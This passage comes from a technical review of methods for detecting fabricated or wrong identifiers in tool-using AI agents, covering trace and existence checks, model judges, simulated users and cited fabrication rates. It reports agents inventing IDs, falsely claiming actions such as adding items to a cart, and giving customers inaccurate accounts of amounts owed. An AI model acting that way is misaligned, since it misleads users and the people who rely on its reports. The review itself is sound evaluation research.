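When the agent should have copied an identifier, the second model's note gives the expected ID and names the tool response that should contain it. A program can confirm that the ID appears in that response and compare it with the one the agent wrote, so a judge does not have to compare two long strings. The judge is more useful when the note explains a derivation but does not state a single value. On ComplexFuncBench, reducing such notes to a statement that the context did not determine the value lowered Qwen3.8-27B's AUROC by 22 points.

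### Judges can be too strict or too lenient

The same judge can make opposite errors on different material. *FinVerify* (Guan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used Claude Haiku 4.5 to judge numerical answers about company finances. On FinQA and TAT-QA, two sets of questions about short passages and tables, the judge rejected 333 and 338 correct answers, respectively. On 357 full agent runs, it rejected only 12 of 167 correct answers but accepted 120 of 190 wrong ones. The judge had different instructions and inputs in the two settings, so a false-alarm rate measured in one can't be assumed to hold in the other.

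Guan and colleagues also tested computed values directly. They asked for subtotals in company accounts after removing the subtotals from the evidence and leaving the figures that add up to them. The judge rejected 247 correct answers, about half of the total. Their own program, which recalculates the values from official filings, rejected 17, but it had the advantage of access to the complete filings, which the judge lacked. Recalculation is still the more direct test when the formula is known.

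False alarms can also make an agent worse if it acts on them. *CAST* reports an experiment in which GPT-4.1 reviewed each action proposed by an agent, Qwen3-32B, and returned any objections so the agent could revise the action. GPT-4.1 rejected about two thirds of the correct actions. Of all the actions it reviewed, 46.8% were correct but rejected, and 24.0% were correct and accepted. The agent's average success rate was 22.8% with this reviewer and 31.7% without one.

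A 4-billion-parameter reviewer trained for the task objected to about 18% of correct actions, and the agent's success rate with it was 31.8%. The benefit of training was clearer when the agent had to complete the same task in all four attempts, which it did for 15.9% of tasks with the trained reviewer, 11.5% without a reviewer and 6.0% with GPT-4.1 as the reviewer. The reviewers judged whole actions, including choices of tool and breaches of policy, so their rates of objection to correct actions are not false-alarm rates for identifiers.

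### Is a missing source already an error?

*CAST* uses a model judge to label training data, with strict instructions to accept an argument only if its value appears verbatim in the conversation, the operator's policies or the tool descriptions. The judge must reject "obvious" values and typical defaults that none of these sources mentions, and treat doubtful values as hallucinated. These rules are meant to stop actions that the agent can't undo, such as refunding the wrong purchase.

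One line of the instructions goes further and requires every value to trace back to a user message or a tool output. Read literally, this would rule out a call that the paper's instructions to the agent present as good practice, in which a user asks about the weather in San Francisco and the agent infers that the temperature should be in Fahrenheit.

Research on summarization supports a more tolerant position. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (2020) argues that a summary may include facts missing from the article if they are true and improve the summary. In *Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization*, Cao, Dong and Cheung (2021) measured how often added details were true. They labelled 2,838 names, dates, numbers and other entities in 800 summaries of XSUM articles, all written by the BART model. The articles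 did not support 862 of these entities, but 441 of the 862 (51%) were correct. For example, one summary used "European Commission President Jean-Claude Juncker" where the article had only "Mr Juncker". The true share may be somewhat higher, because the annotators counted an entity as false if they could find no evidence either way.

Simple word matching identified unsupported entities with 92.9% accuracy. When Cao and colleagues treated every entity missing from the article as false, accuracy fell to 81.3%. Their classifier reached 91.0%. It combines word matching with two other features, the entity's probability under one language model without the article and under another with the article. An entity that stays improbable with the article is more likely to be false. These two features would probably add little for a random record key, which is improbable until the model sees the key itself.

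The strict rule is better for opaque keys such as order numbers, refund IDs and random channel IDs. An agent can't work out a refund's number from its amount or date, or remember it from training. BART, by contrast, could draw on background knowledge, and Cao and colleagues found signs that much of it came from the XSUM training articles. If the log is complete, an opaque key without a source was almost certainly invented or miscopied, unless the agent guessed correctly. It is reasonable to block the action and ask the agent to look up the key, and the evaluator can count the mention as an error after ruling out gaps in the log.

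When an agent can derive a value, a missing source should leave open whether the value is correct. Such values include defaults, dates, web addresses built from known parts, and public codes that a model may have memorised. Guan and colleagues apply this principle in a program that abstains when it can't find the evidence and rejects an answer only when a rule or a source contradicts it. On the 357 agent runs, it accepted 21 wrong answers, compared with the judge's 120, but abstained on 67. Even with abstention, it rejected 65 correct answers.

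Yu and colleagues use a rule between the two positions. Their agent may draw an inference, but it must quote a passage from a tool's output that contains the facts the inference depends on. An evaluator could likewise require an agent that builds a tracking link to quote the shipment number and the delivery company's address.

Many identifiers need both rules because they combine an opaque key with parts that follow a pattern. In the tracking link, the shipment number must appear verbatim in a tool response or the user's message, but the program can rebuild the rest of the address. If it can't, the link should go into an "undecided" group to be checked by lookup or by a person. The evaluator can then hand-check a sample of the flags to estimate how many false alarms remain and correct the rate for them.

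## When does string matching pass an identifier that is wrong?

Trace checks and existence checks can both pass a real identifier that refers to the wrong record. These misses are harder to find than false alarms because an evaluator has to go through everything that passed, rather than just the flagged strings.

### Real identifiers for the wrong record

Tool responses often list several similar records. Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *No Action Without a NOD*, print transcripts of agents handling orders for a simulated shop. In one of them, a customer's order includes three pairs of blue wireless earbuds:

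| Item ID | Water resistance | Battery life | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6452271382 | IPX4 | 4 hours | $258.84 |
| 1646531091 | IPX4 | 6 hours | $232.49 |
| 2757705742 | IPX7 | 4 hours | $258.97 |

The customer wanted to exchange the IPX7 pair for the cheapest pair. The agent found the right IDs, but if it had sent 6452271382 as the item to return, both checks would have passed it. A person reading the log could also overlook the mistake, because that pair differs from the right one only in water resistance and by 13 cents in price.

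The record can also belong to somebody else. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* creates this situation deliberately by changing one argument of an agent's first tool call before the call runs, for example by substituting another patient's identifier. The tool returns the other patient's record, and any identifier the agent copies from it is grounded. The experiment's log stores both the argument the agent wrote and the one that ran, so the switch is easy to find, but when an agent picks the wrong patient by itself, the log contains only the wrong identifier.

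Some identifiers are unique only within one site. If two factories each have a station called ST-04, an agent that queries the wrong factory has still written a valid station code. The evaluator has to check the factory and the station together.

A short invented number can match an unrelated number in the source. The customer with the earbuds lives in Suite 985, so a check that searched the whole customer record would pass an invented branch number 985. If the source set contains m different numbers of n digits, a randomly invented n-digit number matches one with probability m ÷ 10ⁿ. With 50 such numbers, that is 5% for three digits but five in a billion for the shop's ten-digit item IDs. Existence checks have a similar problem when a shop has already used most of its possible numbers.

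Agents sometimes copy the examples in tool descriptions, so those examples should not count as sources. In one case from *Beyond IVR* (Balaji, Mishra and colleagues, 2026), a loan applicant gave a credit score of 720, but the agent reported 700, the example value in the tool's description.

### A transcript labelled "tool hallucination"

Yang and colleagues use the earbuds transcript as their example of "tool hallucination". It contains both a wrong order number and an invented payment ID, and string matching gives a different result for each.

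The customer, played by a language model, did not know the order number. The agent retrieved the customer's account, which listed five orders, and asked which one to use. The customer picked #W9311069. The agent looked it up and found a bookshelf, an espresso machine and three other household items, but no earbuds. It then checked the other four orders and found the earbuds in #W3470184.

A trace check passes #W9311069 because a tool had returned it before the customer chose it. The order also exists and belongs to this customer, so checking existence and ownership would not catch the mistake either. The mistake did no harm, because the agent only read the order and noticed the contents were wrong.

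The replacement cost $26.48 less than the original item, so the shop owed the customer the difference. Later, the agent wrongly told the customer that they owed this amount and that the $17.00 on their gift card could not cover it. The customer offered to pay by credit card, and the agent requested the exchange with the payment ID credit_card_0000000. The account had no credit card, and the tool returned an error.

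An existence check flags that ID. A trace check flags it too, unless it counts examples in tool descriptions as sources and the agent copied the ID from one. The agent may have done so, since the row of zeros looks like a placeholder. Neither check can detect the false statement that led the agent to produce the ID, because every identifier and amount in the message containing that statement was correct.

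The same confusion appears in a run that Yang and colleagues present as a success. Their system, NOD, adds a second model that reviews actions before they change the database. It completed the exchange with the right gift card, but its final message still told the customer about a $9.48 "shortfall". The order record shows only a price difference of $26.48 in the customer's favour.

Yang and colleagues also had GPT-5.1 assign a main cause to each failed run. For ordinary agents built on four Qwen models, the main cause was tool hallucination in 2.4% of retail runs and not doing what the customer wanted in 20.7%. The second figure includes agents that forgot something or got stuck in a loop, so it is not a rate of wrong identifiers. Still, the comparison shows that invented arguments are a small part of what goes wrong.

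The 2.4% may not include every invented argument, because GPT-5.1's instructions introduce the label with a question about calls that damaged the database. The call with the invented credit card did not change the database. Yang and colleagues manually audited 100 labels and agreed with 91.

### Identifiers that a simulated user made up

When a language model plays the customer, a trace check passes any identifier that it invents, because user messages count as sources.

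*EDGEGEN* (2026), which presents a method for generating difficult test tasks, includes an example of this problem from a competing method called TaskBench. A user asks for help with a trip and gives the account ID U55201, which is not in the database. An existence check flags the ID, but the agent has done nothing wrong by looking it up. The reference solution also mistakenly includes the field's name in the expected argument, "user_id U55201", so an agent that sent the plain ID would fail an exact comparison.

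Simulated users sometimes invent values even when told not to. In Balaji and colleagues' JourneyBench benchmark, GPT-4o plays the customer from a written brief, with instructions not to create its own values. In one conversation, the agent asked for an order ID and a payment method. The brief contained no payment method, so the conversation should have stopped there, but the customer chose a credit card.

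The customer also gave an order ID, AB123C4567D, but Balaji and colleagues treat only the payment method as invented. JourneyBench uses prewritten tool responses to steer each conversation along a planned path, so the validation tool would have accepted any order ID, including an invented one. Unless a tool looks up an identifier, its reply is not evidence that the identifier exists. JourneyBench also compares the agent's arguments with the expected ones, so the agent's score would drop if the customer invented an order ID.

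The simplest solution is to run a trace check on the simulated user as well. The simulated user's source set is its brief plus anything the agent has told it. If the simulated user writes an identifier that appears in neither, the evaluator can discard the run or report it separately.

A simulated user can also give the agent too much help. In *Evaluating Open-Weight E-Commerce Agents with Environment-Grounded Verification*, Shah and Sáez de Ocáriz Borde (2026) let the model that plays the shopper read the tool responses but forbid it to quote product identifiers, prices or stock levels from them. After a failed search, the shopper still sometimes gave the exact name of the target product, which made the next search easy. The agent's identifier is then grounded and correct, but a real customer might not have given that help.

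How often a simulated user causes a failure depends heavily on how the evaluator sets it up. Kantharuban and Mueller (2026), in *CUEing User Simulators*, compared simulated conversations with 483 human ones on airline and retail tasks. They attributed each failed conversation to the user, the agent or the environment. With Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite as the customer, the share of failures caused by the user differed from the share in human conversations by 6 to 67 percentage points, depending on how they gave the model a personality. These figures cover every kind of user error, not just invented identifiers.

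### Real codes with the wrong meaning

The Human Phenotype Ontology (HPO) is a list of about 19,000 abnormalities that doctors use to describe rare diseases. Each term has a name and a code. Ataxia is HP:0001251 and seizure is HP:0001250, so a code with one wrong digit can still be valid but record the wrong symptom.

Zhong, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing the Accuracy of Human Phenotype Ontology Identification*, gave 27 images of patients to ChatGPT-4o and asked for the most obvious HPO terms with their codes. The model had no tools, so a trace check would have flagged every code, right or wrong. The test is more useful for showing what an existence check misses.

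ChatGPT-4o gave 117 terms, each with a code. Zhong and colleagues found that 67 of the codes were incorrect and that 40 of the terms were not on the HPO website. These counts must overlap. For one Llama model, the same two counts were 62 and 26 out of only 63 terms. A term that doesn't exist can't have a correct code, so the 40 are presumably among the 67. The 117 answers then divide as follows:

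| Term | Code | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Exists | Correct | 50 |
| Exists | Incorrect | 27 |
| Does not exist | Incorrect | 40 |

An existence check on the names would catch 40 of the 67 errors and miss the other 27 (40%). A check on the codes could catch more or fewer, because the counts do not include how many of the incorrect codes belong to other terms.

String matching could pass many made-up HPO codes because they happen to belong to real terms. *Predicting Failures of LLMs to Link Biomedical Ontology Terms to Identifiers* (Hier, Platt and Obafemi-Ajayi, 2025) reports that 34% of the 18,988 HPO codes begin with three zeros. That is about 6,460 of the 10,000 possible seven-digit codes that begin this way, so a random one would belong to a real term about 65% of the time, compared with 0.2% for a random seven-digit number.

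In a much larger test, Hier and colleagues also gave two models the name of every HPO term and asked for its code. GPT-4o got 8.8% right and Llama 3.1 405B got 9.3%. All the names were real, so an existence check on names would have caught none of the errors. About 40% of HPO terms have never been used to describe a disease in the ontology's records, and the two models almost never gave the correct codes for those. ChatGPT-4o did much better in Zhong and colleagues' test, giving correct codes for 50 of the 77 real terms (65%), probably because the obvious signs in a picture tend to be common terms.

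In *From memorization to generalization*, Pericharla, Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi (2026) explain that these codes are difficult because nothing about HP:0001337 suggests that it means tremor, so a model has to memorise the connection. The gene symbol TP53, by contrast, resembles the name "tumor protein p53". When they trained a small Llama model on 600 HPO terms, it learned little about the codes for other terms. They consider looking up the code more reliable. The models in all three studies date from 2024, so these percentages do not describe current models, but any model can have trouble with a code it has rarely seen.

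Zhong and colleagues argue that a wrong code does little harm if the name is right, because diagnostic software can use the name. Junior doctors given ChatGPT-4o's suggestions, which they then looked up themselves, described 67.4% of the images correctly, compared with 20.4% for doctors without the suggestions. But an agent may pass only the code to the next tool, and that tool will read HP:0001250 as seizure even if the agent generated it for ataxia.

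### Correct identifiers with false details

An agent can copy an identifier correctly and get the details beside it wrong. Hoang tested this in *Structured Hallucination in Tool-Using Agents*, a study for the 2026 ICML conference, using a travel agent already in commercial use. The agent received lists of real flights and had to present them to the user. Hoang ran 50 queries under each of four conditions, 200 trials in total. In three conditions, the model rewrote the list as a formatted table or in one of two versions of JSON, a standard data format. It corrupted between 11% and 13% of the cells, with errors such as wrong times, abbreviated names and missing rows.

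In the fourth condition, the software sent the tool's data directly to the user, bypassing the model, so there were no copying errors. The 11–13% therefore applies only to the 150 trials in which the model rewrote the data. It also counts changes to any field, including changes that may be harmless, so it is not a rate of wrong flight numbers.

A trace check can miss many of these errors. A departure time copied from the next row is still in the source set, so it passes. If the agent omits a row, the program has nothing to check, because it examines only what the agent wrote. Checking the format doesn't help either, since a wrong time can be valid JSON.

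A follow-up study, *Fidelity Collapses with Table Size, Not Turn Count* (2026), tested four models on longer and longer parts of one flight list. Accuracy fell as the list grew, but not as the conversation went on. An evaluator who tests only short tool responses could therefore underestimate the problem.

False details also include claims about what the agent did. Shah and Sáez de Ocáriz Borde tested eight open models as shopping assistants, with 160 conversations each. A model extracts the concrete claims from each of the assistant's answers and sorts them into three types:

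- **Actions**, such as saying that a product is now in the cart. A program looks for a matching call in the tool log.
- **Numbers**, such as a price or total. The program compares them with the catalogue and the contents of the cart.
- **Attributes**, such as a material or feature. A model judge compares them with the product's row in the catalogue.

The rates for four of the eight models show why it helps to keep these separate:

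| Model | Invented actions | Wrong numbers | Unsupported attributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 30B | 15.8% | 2.9% | 25.2% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 6.0% | 3.3% | 23.6% |
| Gemma4 31B | 7.6% | 1.1% | 5.6% |
| Qwen3.6 27B | 5.0% | 4.2% | 5.0% |

GPT-OSS 20B and Qwen3.6 27B had similar rates of unsupported actions and numbers, but GPT-OSS 20B's rate of unsupported attributes was almost five times as high. If a model names a real product but makes up a feature, the product ID still passes a trace check.

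The attribute rates are less certain than the other two because they depend on a language model's judgment. Shah and Sáez de Ocáriz Borde used Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the judge and did not compare its verdicts with human labels. When GPT-5.4 rescored 300 conversations from two of the assistants, it flagged more violations, and its overall hallucination scores were about 5 percentage points lower on average.

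### Checking the identifier against its record

A program can catch these errors by looking up the record that an identifier refers to and comparing it with what the agent said about it. For an HPO code, it would compare the official name with the name the agent wrote. This would catch all 67 of ChatGPT-4o's errors, although the program would need a list of synonyms to avoid flagging correct answers.

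For a table of flights, the program can use the flight number and date to find the right row in the tool response, then compare the other cells with that row. Searching for each value separately would accept a time that belongs to another flight. The program should also compare the number of rows to detect missing ones.

Tool calls are harder to check this way because they often contain an ID but no description, so the program has to take the description from the user's request. In the earbuds example, the customer asked to return the IPX7 pair, but the record for 6452271382 lists IPX4. A rule can catch that mismatch if the request uses the same terms as the catalogue. Otherwise, a model has to interpret the request.

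#### Matching fields

The program can also restrict which fields an identifier may come from. If a branch number must come from a field that contains branch numbers, Suite 985 no longer counts as a source. The same rule would catch the agent that sent the museum's local ID to a tool that needed its Wikidata ID.

The evaluator has to work out which fields correspond, because tools name them differently. In Yang and colleagues' shop, a customer's order numbers are in a field called `orders`, but the tools accept them as `order_id`. Another tool returns a customer's ID as plain text with no field name.

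String matching can also pass a payment ID that comes from the right kind of field but belongs to another customer. To catch this, the program should follow the order to its customer, then check that the payment method is on that customer's account.

#### Replaying the state

Some identifiers are right only at certain times. An order number is right for a cancellation while the order is pending, but not after delivery. To check this, a program can *replay the state*: start from the initial data and apply each successful change in order, which reconstructs the contents of the database at every step.

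Shah and Sáez de Ocáriz Borde replay the shopping cart to check whether a product was in it when the assistant said it was, and whether the total was correct. They also examined which records an evaluator needs for each kind of question. Messages and tool calls alone were not enough to verify prices, stock or product features, so the evaluator must also keep a copy of the catalogue.

#### Checking what the customer wanted

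An identifier can pass all of these checks and still refer to something the customer didn't want. In another of Yang and colleagues' transcripts, a customer asked for the waterproof camera with the highest resolution. Two available models fitted that description, one black and one silver. The agent ordered the silver one without asking. In another run of the same task, the agent asked first, and the customer chose the black one.

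Shah and Sáez de Ocáriz Borde can detect unwanted purchases because they write a hidden shopping list before each conversation. Qwen3.5 35B found more of the wanted items than any other model, but about 11% of the items in its final carts were not on the list. This method works less well when a customer would accept several products or changes their mind during the conversation.

Real customers don't supply a hidden list, but an evaluator can check whether they confirmed a product before the agent added it to the cart. GPT-OSS 20B didn't wait for confirmation in 15.3% of its additions.

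## How often do agents fabricate identifiers, and what lowers the rate?

Published fabrication rates range from zero to more than half, largely depending on whether the agent had a way to find the right identifier. Many models make up a value when neither the request nor the tools supply one. A model that must choose from a list of valid values can't make one up, but it can still choose the wrong one.

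### A factory agent without station codes

*The Semantic Training Gap*, by Grama Chethan of Siemens, reports the most direct experiment. The experiment followed the case in which an agent requested records for a station called BOND-1, got no rows, and praised quality at the bonding station. The station's real code was S4, because it was fourth on a line of six. It had the highest rate of non-conformances on the line that week.

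Chethan then simulated 30 days of work in each of six industries: aerospace, pharmaceuticals, cars, electronics, food and drink, and warehousing. The open model Qwen3-32B had 12 tools for analysing the data and received one question per tool in each industry, or 72 in total. The questions referred to things by everyday names, such as "the bonding station". Chethan ran them under two conditions. In the first, parameters such as `station_id` accepted any text. In the second, the parameters were *enumerated*, meaning the tool's schema listed the permitted values (S1 to S6, for example). The schema also explained what each value referred to.

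The model invented 31 identifiers (43%) with free text and none with enumerated parameters. The invented identifiers looked like plausible factory codes, such as TABLET-PRESS-1 and CNC-BAY-A. The free-text rate ranged from 33% in warehousing to 50% in pharmaceuticals and food, but with 12 questions per industry, that is a difference of only two identifiers.

The 43% is how often the model guessed wrongly when it had little chance of knowing the answer. The free-text condition did not supply the valid codes, and nothing about a bonding station suggests the code S4. The tools analysed things like downtime and supplier performance, and none listed the codes. A trace check would probably have flagged even the correct guesses. An agent that can look up codes, or ask for them, might do much better.

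The published counts also conflict. The results table divides the 72 free-text queries into 31 with hallucinated identifiers, 27 valid queries with empty results, and 14 correct ones. But according to the text, 27 of the 31 hallucinated identifiers produced the empty results and the other four caused database errors, which leaves 27 queries unexplained. The text also reports that only 14 identifiers matched the database, so 58 of the 72 (81%) did not. Three of those 14 were right for a different industry, although the table counts all 14 as correct. Depending on which statements are accurate, the share of identifiers that did not exist could be from 43% to 81%.

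### Coding agents and missing files

A coding agent can usually find a file's name by listing the folder. Shan, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *StateMirror*, studied how often such agents still get names and paths wrong. They define a hallucinated tool call as one that assumes something false about the workspace. If φ(a) is the set of conditions that call a needs, and s is the state of the workspace just before the call, then the violated conditions are

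H(a, s) = {p in φ(a) : p is false in s}

The call counts as hallucinated if this set isn't empty. One example is a command that imports `env` from a module that contains only `Env`.

Shan and colleagues found a hallucinated call in 1,931 of 4,398 runs (43.9%) of SWE-agent, a program that fixes bugs in Python code. The rate was 46.6% among the 3,560 failed runs and 32.3% among the 838 successful ones. They drew these runs from a public set of 80,036, keeping at most one failed and one successful run per bug report. A program picked out calls that had caused errors, and two of the researchers compared each one with the workspace as it was when the call was made.

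Failed runs were also longer, at about 30 calls each, compared with 16 for successful runs, so they had more chances to go wrong. The per-call rates are much closer, at 8.2% for failed runs and 6.2% for successful ones. The overall rate is 7.9% (9,595 of 120,801 calls).

Not all of these errors concern identifiers:

| False assumption about | Share of hallucinated calls |
|---|---|
| Files, paths and the current folder | 43.3% |
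| Python packages, modules and names within them | 41.9% |
| The format of the tool call | 12.7% |
| The state of the editor, such as which file is open | 2.0% |

Between 43% and 85% of the errors therefore involve identifiers, depending on whether names in code count. Errors about files and folders alone occurred in 3.4% of all calls and 26% of runs. These figures are not rates of fabrication, because a real package such as numpy counts as an error if it isn't installed in the workspace, and so does a real file that the agent looks for in the wrong folder. The figures also exclude cases where the agent opens the wrong file but that file exists, since this causes no error message.

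The runs also come from old models. Nebius' *OpenHands trajectories with Qwen3 Coder 480B* says they were produced with Qwen2.5-72B and Llama 3 70B, both from 2024. When Shan and colleagues ran SWE-agent with the newer Qwen3.8-27B, their automatic detector issued warnings for 50 of 3,829 actions (1.3%). It found errors worth blocking in 79 of 475 runs with that model (17%). The tasks were different. The detector also caught only 72% of bad calls in its main test, so the true rates are probably somewhat higher, but missed errors alone are unlikely to explain a fall from 7.9% to 1.3%.

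### When the request leaves something out

Xiong, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Butterfly Effects in Toolchains*, took requests that an agent had handled correctly and damaged them in various ways. They used four models (GPT-3.5-Turbo, GPT-4o-mini, ToolLLaMA-v2 and Qwen2.5-Plus), with 600 runs for each. They then compared the agent's new tool calls with its original ones and sorted the failures into five types:

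- **Missing information**: the agent leaves out a parameter that the task needs.
- **Redundant information**: it adds a restriction that the user didn't ask for.
- **Hallucination name**: it uses a parameter name that the tool doesn't have, such as `query` instead of `q`.
- **Task deviation**: it gives a value that doesn't fit the task, such as the wrong region, date or ID.
- **Specification mismatch**: it gives a value of the wrong type or format.

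Xiong and colleagues count invented record numbers as task deviation, a category that also includes many other wrong values. When they deleted one value from the user's request, task deviation occurred in 42% to 59% of runs, depending on the model and the deleted value. The models often filled the gap with a value of their own. Changes to the tool responses, such as renaming fields or putting "ID_" in front of IDs, led to task deviation in only 0.7% to 20% of runs. The separate "hallucination name" rate, which was never above 3.7%, does not include invented record numbers.

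As in the factory experiment, the high rates come from requests that lack the necessary information. They indicate the risk when a customer forgets to give an order number, but they are a poor estimate of how often an agent miscopies a number it was given.

### Newer models

Tests of 2026 models tend to measure fabricated identifiers together with related errors. In *You Know What I Mean*, Fuchs, Katz and Goldberg (2026) collected 400 developer chats containing a link to a GitHub item. They replaced the link with a phrase such as "I opened a ticket for this" and asked agents to find the item and submit its exact address. With up to ten tool calls, Gemini 3 Flash succeeded in 67.0% of cases, Claude Opus 4.7 in 63.3% and DeepSeek-V4-Pro in 60.3%. The failures include real addresses of the wrong items as well as fabricated ones, so the failure rate is only an upper bound on the fabrication rate.

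In *Understanding and Mitigating Hallucination Escape in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Qi, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested how often models choose a wrong or unavailable tool. Four recent strong models did so in 3.9% to 8.6% of queries. The rates rose to between 19.6% and 31.4% when the researchers replaced the correct tool with an equivalent one under another name. Their experiments on six models also showed that models tended to produce particular tool names, even when given no list of tools. Although tool names are not record identifiers, the result suggests that an agent tested only on familiar names may do worse on a company's own system.

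The closest figures for the strongest late-2026 models come from AgenticFinBench, where GPT-6 Astra had almost no hallucinations. But that benchmark checks factual claims, not identifiers.

### Why the percentages cannot be ranked

| Study | Models | What counts as an error | Compared with | Divided by | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The Semantic Training Gap* | Qwen3-32B | Invented code in a tool call | Factory database | 72 queries | 43% with free text, 0% with lists |
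| Shan and colleagues, older runs | Qwen2.5-72B, Llama 3 70B | Call that assumes something false | Workspace, checked by people | 4,398 runs | 43.9% |
| Shan and colleagues, newer runs | Qwen3.8-27B | The same | Workspace, checked by a program | 3,829 actions | 1.3% |
| Xiong and colleagues | Four models, including GPT-4o-mini | Value that doesn't fit the task | The agent's earlier correct run | 600 runs per model, with a value deleted | 42–59% |
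| Fuchs and colleagues | Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Opus 4.7 | Anything but the right address | The original link | 400 chats | 33–37% |
| Qi and colleagues | Four recent strong models | Wrong or unavailable tool | List of tools | Queries | 3.9–8.6%, or 19.6–31.4% after renaming |
| *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* | 13 models | Fabricated tool use | Log of calls | Runs with a wrong answer | 0–42.5% |

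The rates of about 43% in the first two studies match only by coincidence. The factory figure is per query, with one tool call each, while the coding figure is per run, with an average of 27 calls. Per call, the rate is 43% for the factory agent and 7.9% for the coding agent. Even these rates aren't directly comparable, because the factory agent had to guess, while the coding agent could look at the files.

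The studies also selected their cases differently. Xiong and colleagues started with successful runs and removed information, which produces many errors by design. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* calculated its rates only on runs that had gone wrong, so a model that rarely fails could have a high rate and still fabricate very little overall.

The program that runs the model can matter as much as the model itself. In the same study, proprietary models failed in 469 runs without receiving any tool response. In 462 of these, the model had written a tool call and a final answer in the same message. The program accepted the answer and ended the run before the tool ran, so the answer contained the model's prediction of the result. Qwen2.5-14B made tool calls in 61% of runs with this program and in 93.5% when it used its built-in tool-call format.

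### Lists of valid values

An enumerated parameter keeps an invented code out of the database as long as the software enforces the list. Chethan's 0% follows from this design and should hold for any model. The experiment doesn't isolate the list's effect, because the enumerated condition also supplied descriptions and relationships from an ontology. Chethan expects a plain list to remove most of the invented codes.

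A plain list of valid identifiers might only lead a model to choose a wrong identifier instead of inventing one. A model given only the codes S1 to S6, with no descriptions, has a one-in-six chance of guessing the bonding station. If it picks S3, the query returns real data about riveting, and the mistake is harder to notice than if the result were empty. The list must also match the site, because S4 is bonding in the simulated aerospace factory but tablet compression in the pharmaceutical one.

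All 72 enumerated queries returned correct results, so the model had little trouble choosing when it had descriptions. But the lists were short, with six stations in five of the industries and 14 in the sixth. Chethan says that longer lists don't make models choose less accurately, but the experiment did not test this.

Enumerated parameters also make the usual trace and existence checks uninformative, because every code on the list passes both. An evaluator has to check whether the code belongs to the station the user named.

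Lists work best for small, stable sets such as stations, warehouses and return reasons. A shop can't put 60,000 order numbers into a tool's schema, and a list made this morning would already lack the latest orders.

### Lookup tools

For records that change often, an agent needs a tool that can find the identifier. In Agent-Diff, 66% of the tasks don't state the identifiers the agent needs, so it has to search for them. Pysklo and colleagues found that, after an error, looking up the correct value predicted a higher task score in eight of nine models, and repeating the same call predicted failure in eight of nine. These are correlations, and agents may look things up more often on tasks they can already handle.

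Fuchs and colleagues tested the effect of lookups more directly by varying how many tool calls Gemini 3 Flash could make. On 280 of the chats, its success rate rose from 23% with one call to 64% with six and 74% with 16. Most of the stronger agents' remaining failures occurred because the right item never appeared in their search results. When it did appear, they chose it 87% to 91% of the time. More searching wouldn't necessarily fix the other 9% to 13% of cases, because the right item was already in the results.

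A lookup can also return several identifiers for the same record, as with the museum. To handle this, *From State to Action* adds a step in which the agent finds the row that matches the user's choice, then takes the value from the field that the next tool requires.

Lookups sometimes fail, and agents may then go back to guessing. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) tests this by giving agents an unusable response to a correct call. A model judge classifies whether the agent reported the failure honestly, refused in a misleading way, hedged or made up a value. Tests of identifiers should include such failures, because an agent that copies identifiers perfectly may still invent one when the database is down.

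### Rejecting a bad identifier

Software can also check each call before running it and send back an error if the identifier is invalid. In Chethan's system, a call with BOND-1 produces an error that lists S1 to S6, and the agent tries again with S4. Chethan describes this exchange but does not measure how often the second attempt is right.

An error message without useful detail may not help an agent correct a made-up identifier. In an example from Xiong and colleagues, a user asked for three research papers on dark matter, and the agent added the made-up paper IDs "0,1,2,3" to its search. The tool returned only "incorrect ID format". The agent said it would correct the list, sent the same one again, and gave up.

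Shan and colleagues' detector gives more specific feedback. It identifies the files, modules and names a call needs, checks for them without running the call, and reports any that are missing to the agent. In a test with 100 hallucinated calls, agents fixed 95 after one warning. In four of the other five cases, the agent replaced a missing name with a similar one that didn't exist either. Seven of the 95 corrected calls contained a new error. In live runs, the first replacement worked in 45 of 46 cases.

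These warnings identify the problem but don't necessarily list the valid values. Akash and Gupta's error message for invented tool names also seemed to work without listing the real tools, so a specific message may be enough when the agent can look up the valid values itself. A factory agent with no directory of stations would still need a list of them.

Fixing calls does not always help an agent complete more tasks. In the 79 Qwen3.8 runs where the detector found an error worth blocking, blocking it reduced the agent's running time by 15.8% and the amount of text it processed by 11.8%. But the agent solved 48 of the 79 tasks with or without blocking.

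Rejection also doesn't stop the model from inventing identifiers, so the log should include rejected attempts and the value the agent chose next. If a user asks about a painting station in a factory that doesn't have one, the agent should say so, but a list of six valid codes may encourage it to pick one of them instead.

### Training against errors

Methods that reduce tool errors on familiar tools can fail on others. Qi and colleagues tested five published methods on two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3.5 9B. Some retrain the model, and others adjust its internal activity while it runs. On the tool definitions used for tuning, the methods reduced wrong tool choices by an average of 8 percentage points. But every method increased errors when the correct tool was renamed, and none lowered the average error rate across all six sets of definitions.

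The methods also had almost no effect on errors in the arguments, where record identifiers appear. Among calls to the right tool, the argument error rate changed by at most 1.5 percentage points.

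## How can the check itself be tested and its rate corrected?

False alarms push a measured rate up, and misses push it down. To find out how far, people have to label a sample of identifiers so that the evaluator can compare their labels with the check's verdicts. Two numbers summarise the comparison:

- **Sensitivity** is the share of fabricated identifiers that the check flags.
- **Specificity** is the share of legitimate identifiers that it passes.

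A specificity of 98% means a false-alarm rate of 2%. Papers on model judges often swap the definitions of sensitivity and specificity because they treat a correct answer as the thing to detect.

### Why label identifiers that passed?

Labelling only the flagged identifiers is tempting, because there are few of them and many are errors. It shows how many flags are false alarms, but it can't reveal a single miss. Medical researchers call a milder form of this problem *verification bias*. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* illustrates it with a hypothetical cancer screening of 500 people:

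| Scan | People | Had a biopsy | Cancer found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal | 100 | 75 | 50 |
| Normal | 400 | 40 | 5 |

Among people who had a biopsy, the scan caught 50 of 55 cancers, a sensitivity of 91%. But only a tenth of the people with normal scans had a biopsy. If, within each scan group, cancer was as common in people who didn't have a biopsy as in those who did, there were about 67 cancers among people with abnormal scans and 50 among those with normal scans, and the true sensitivity is 57%.

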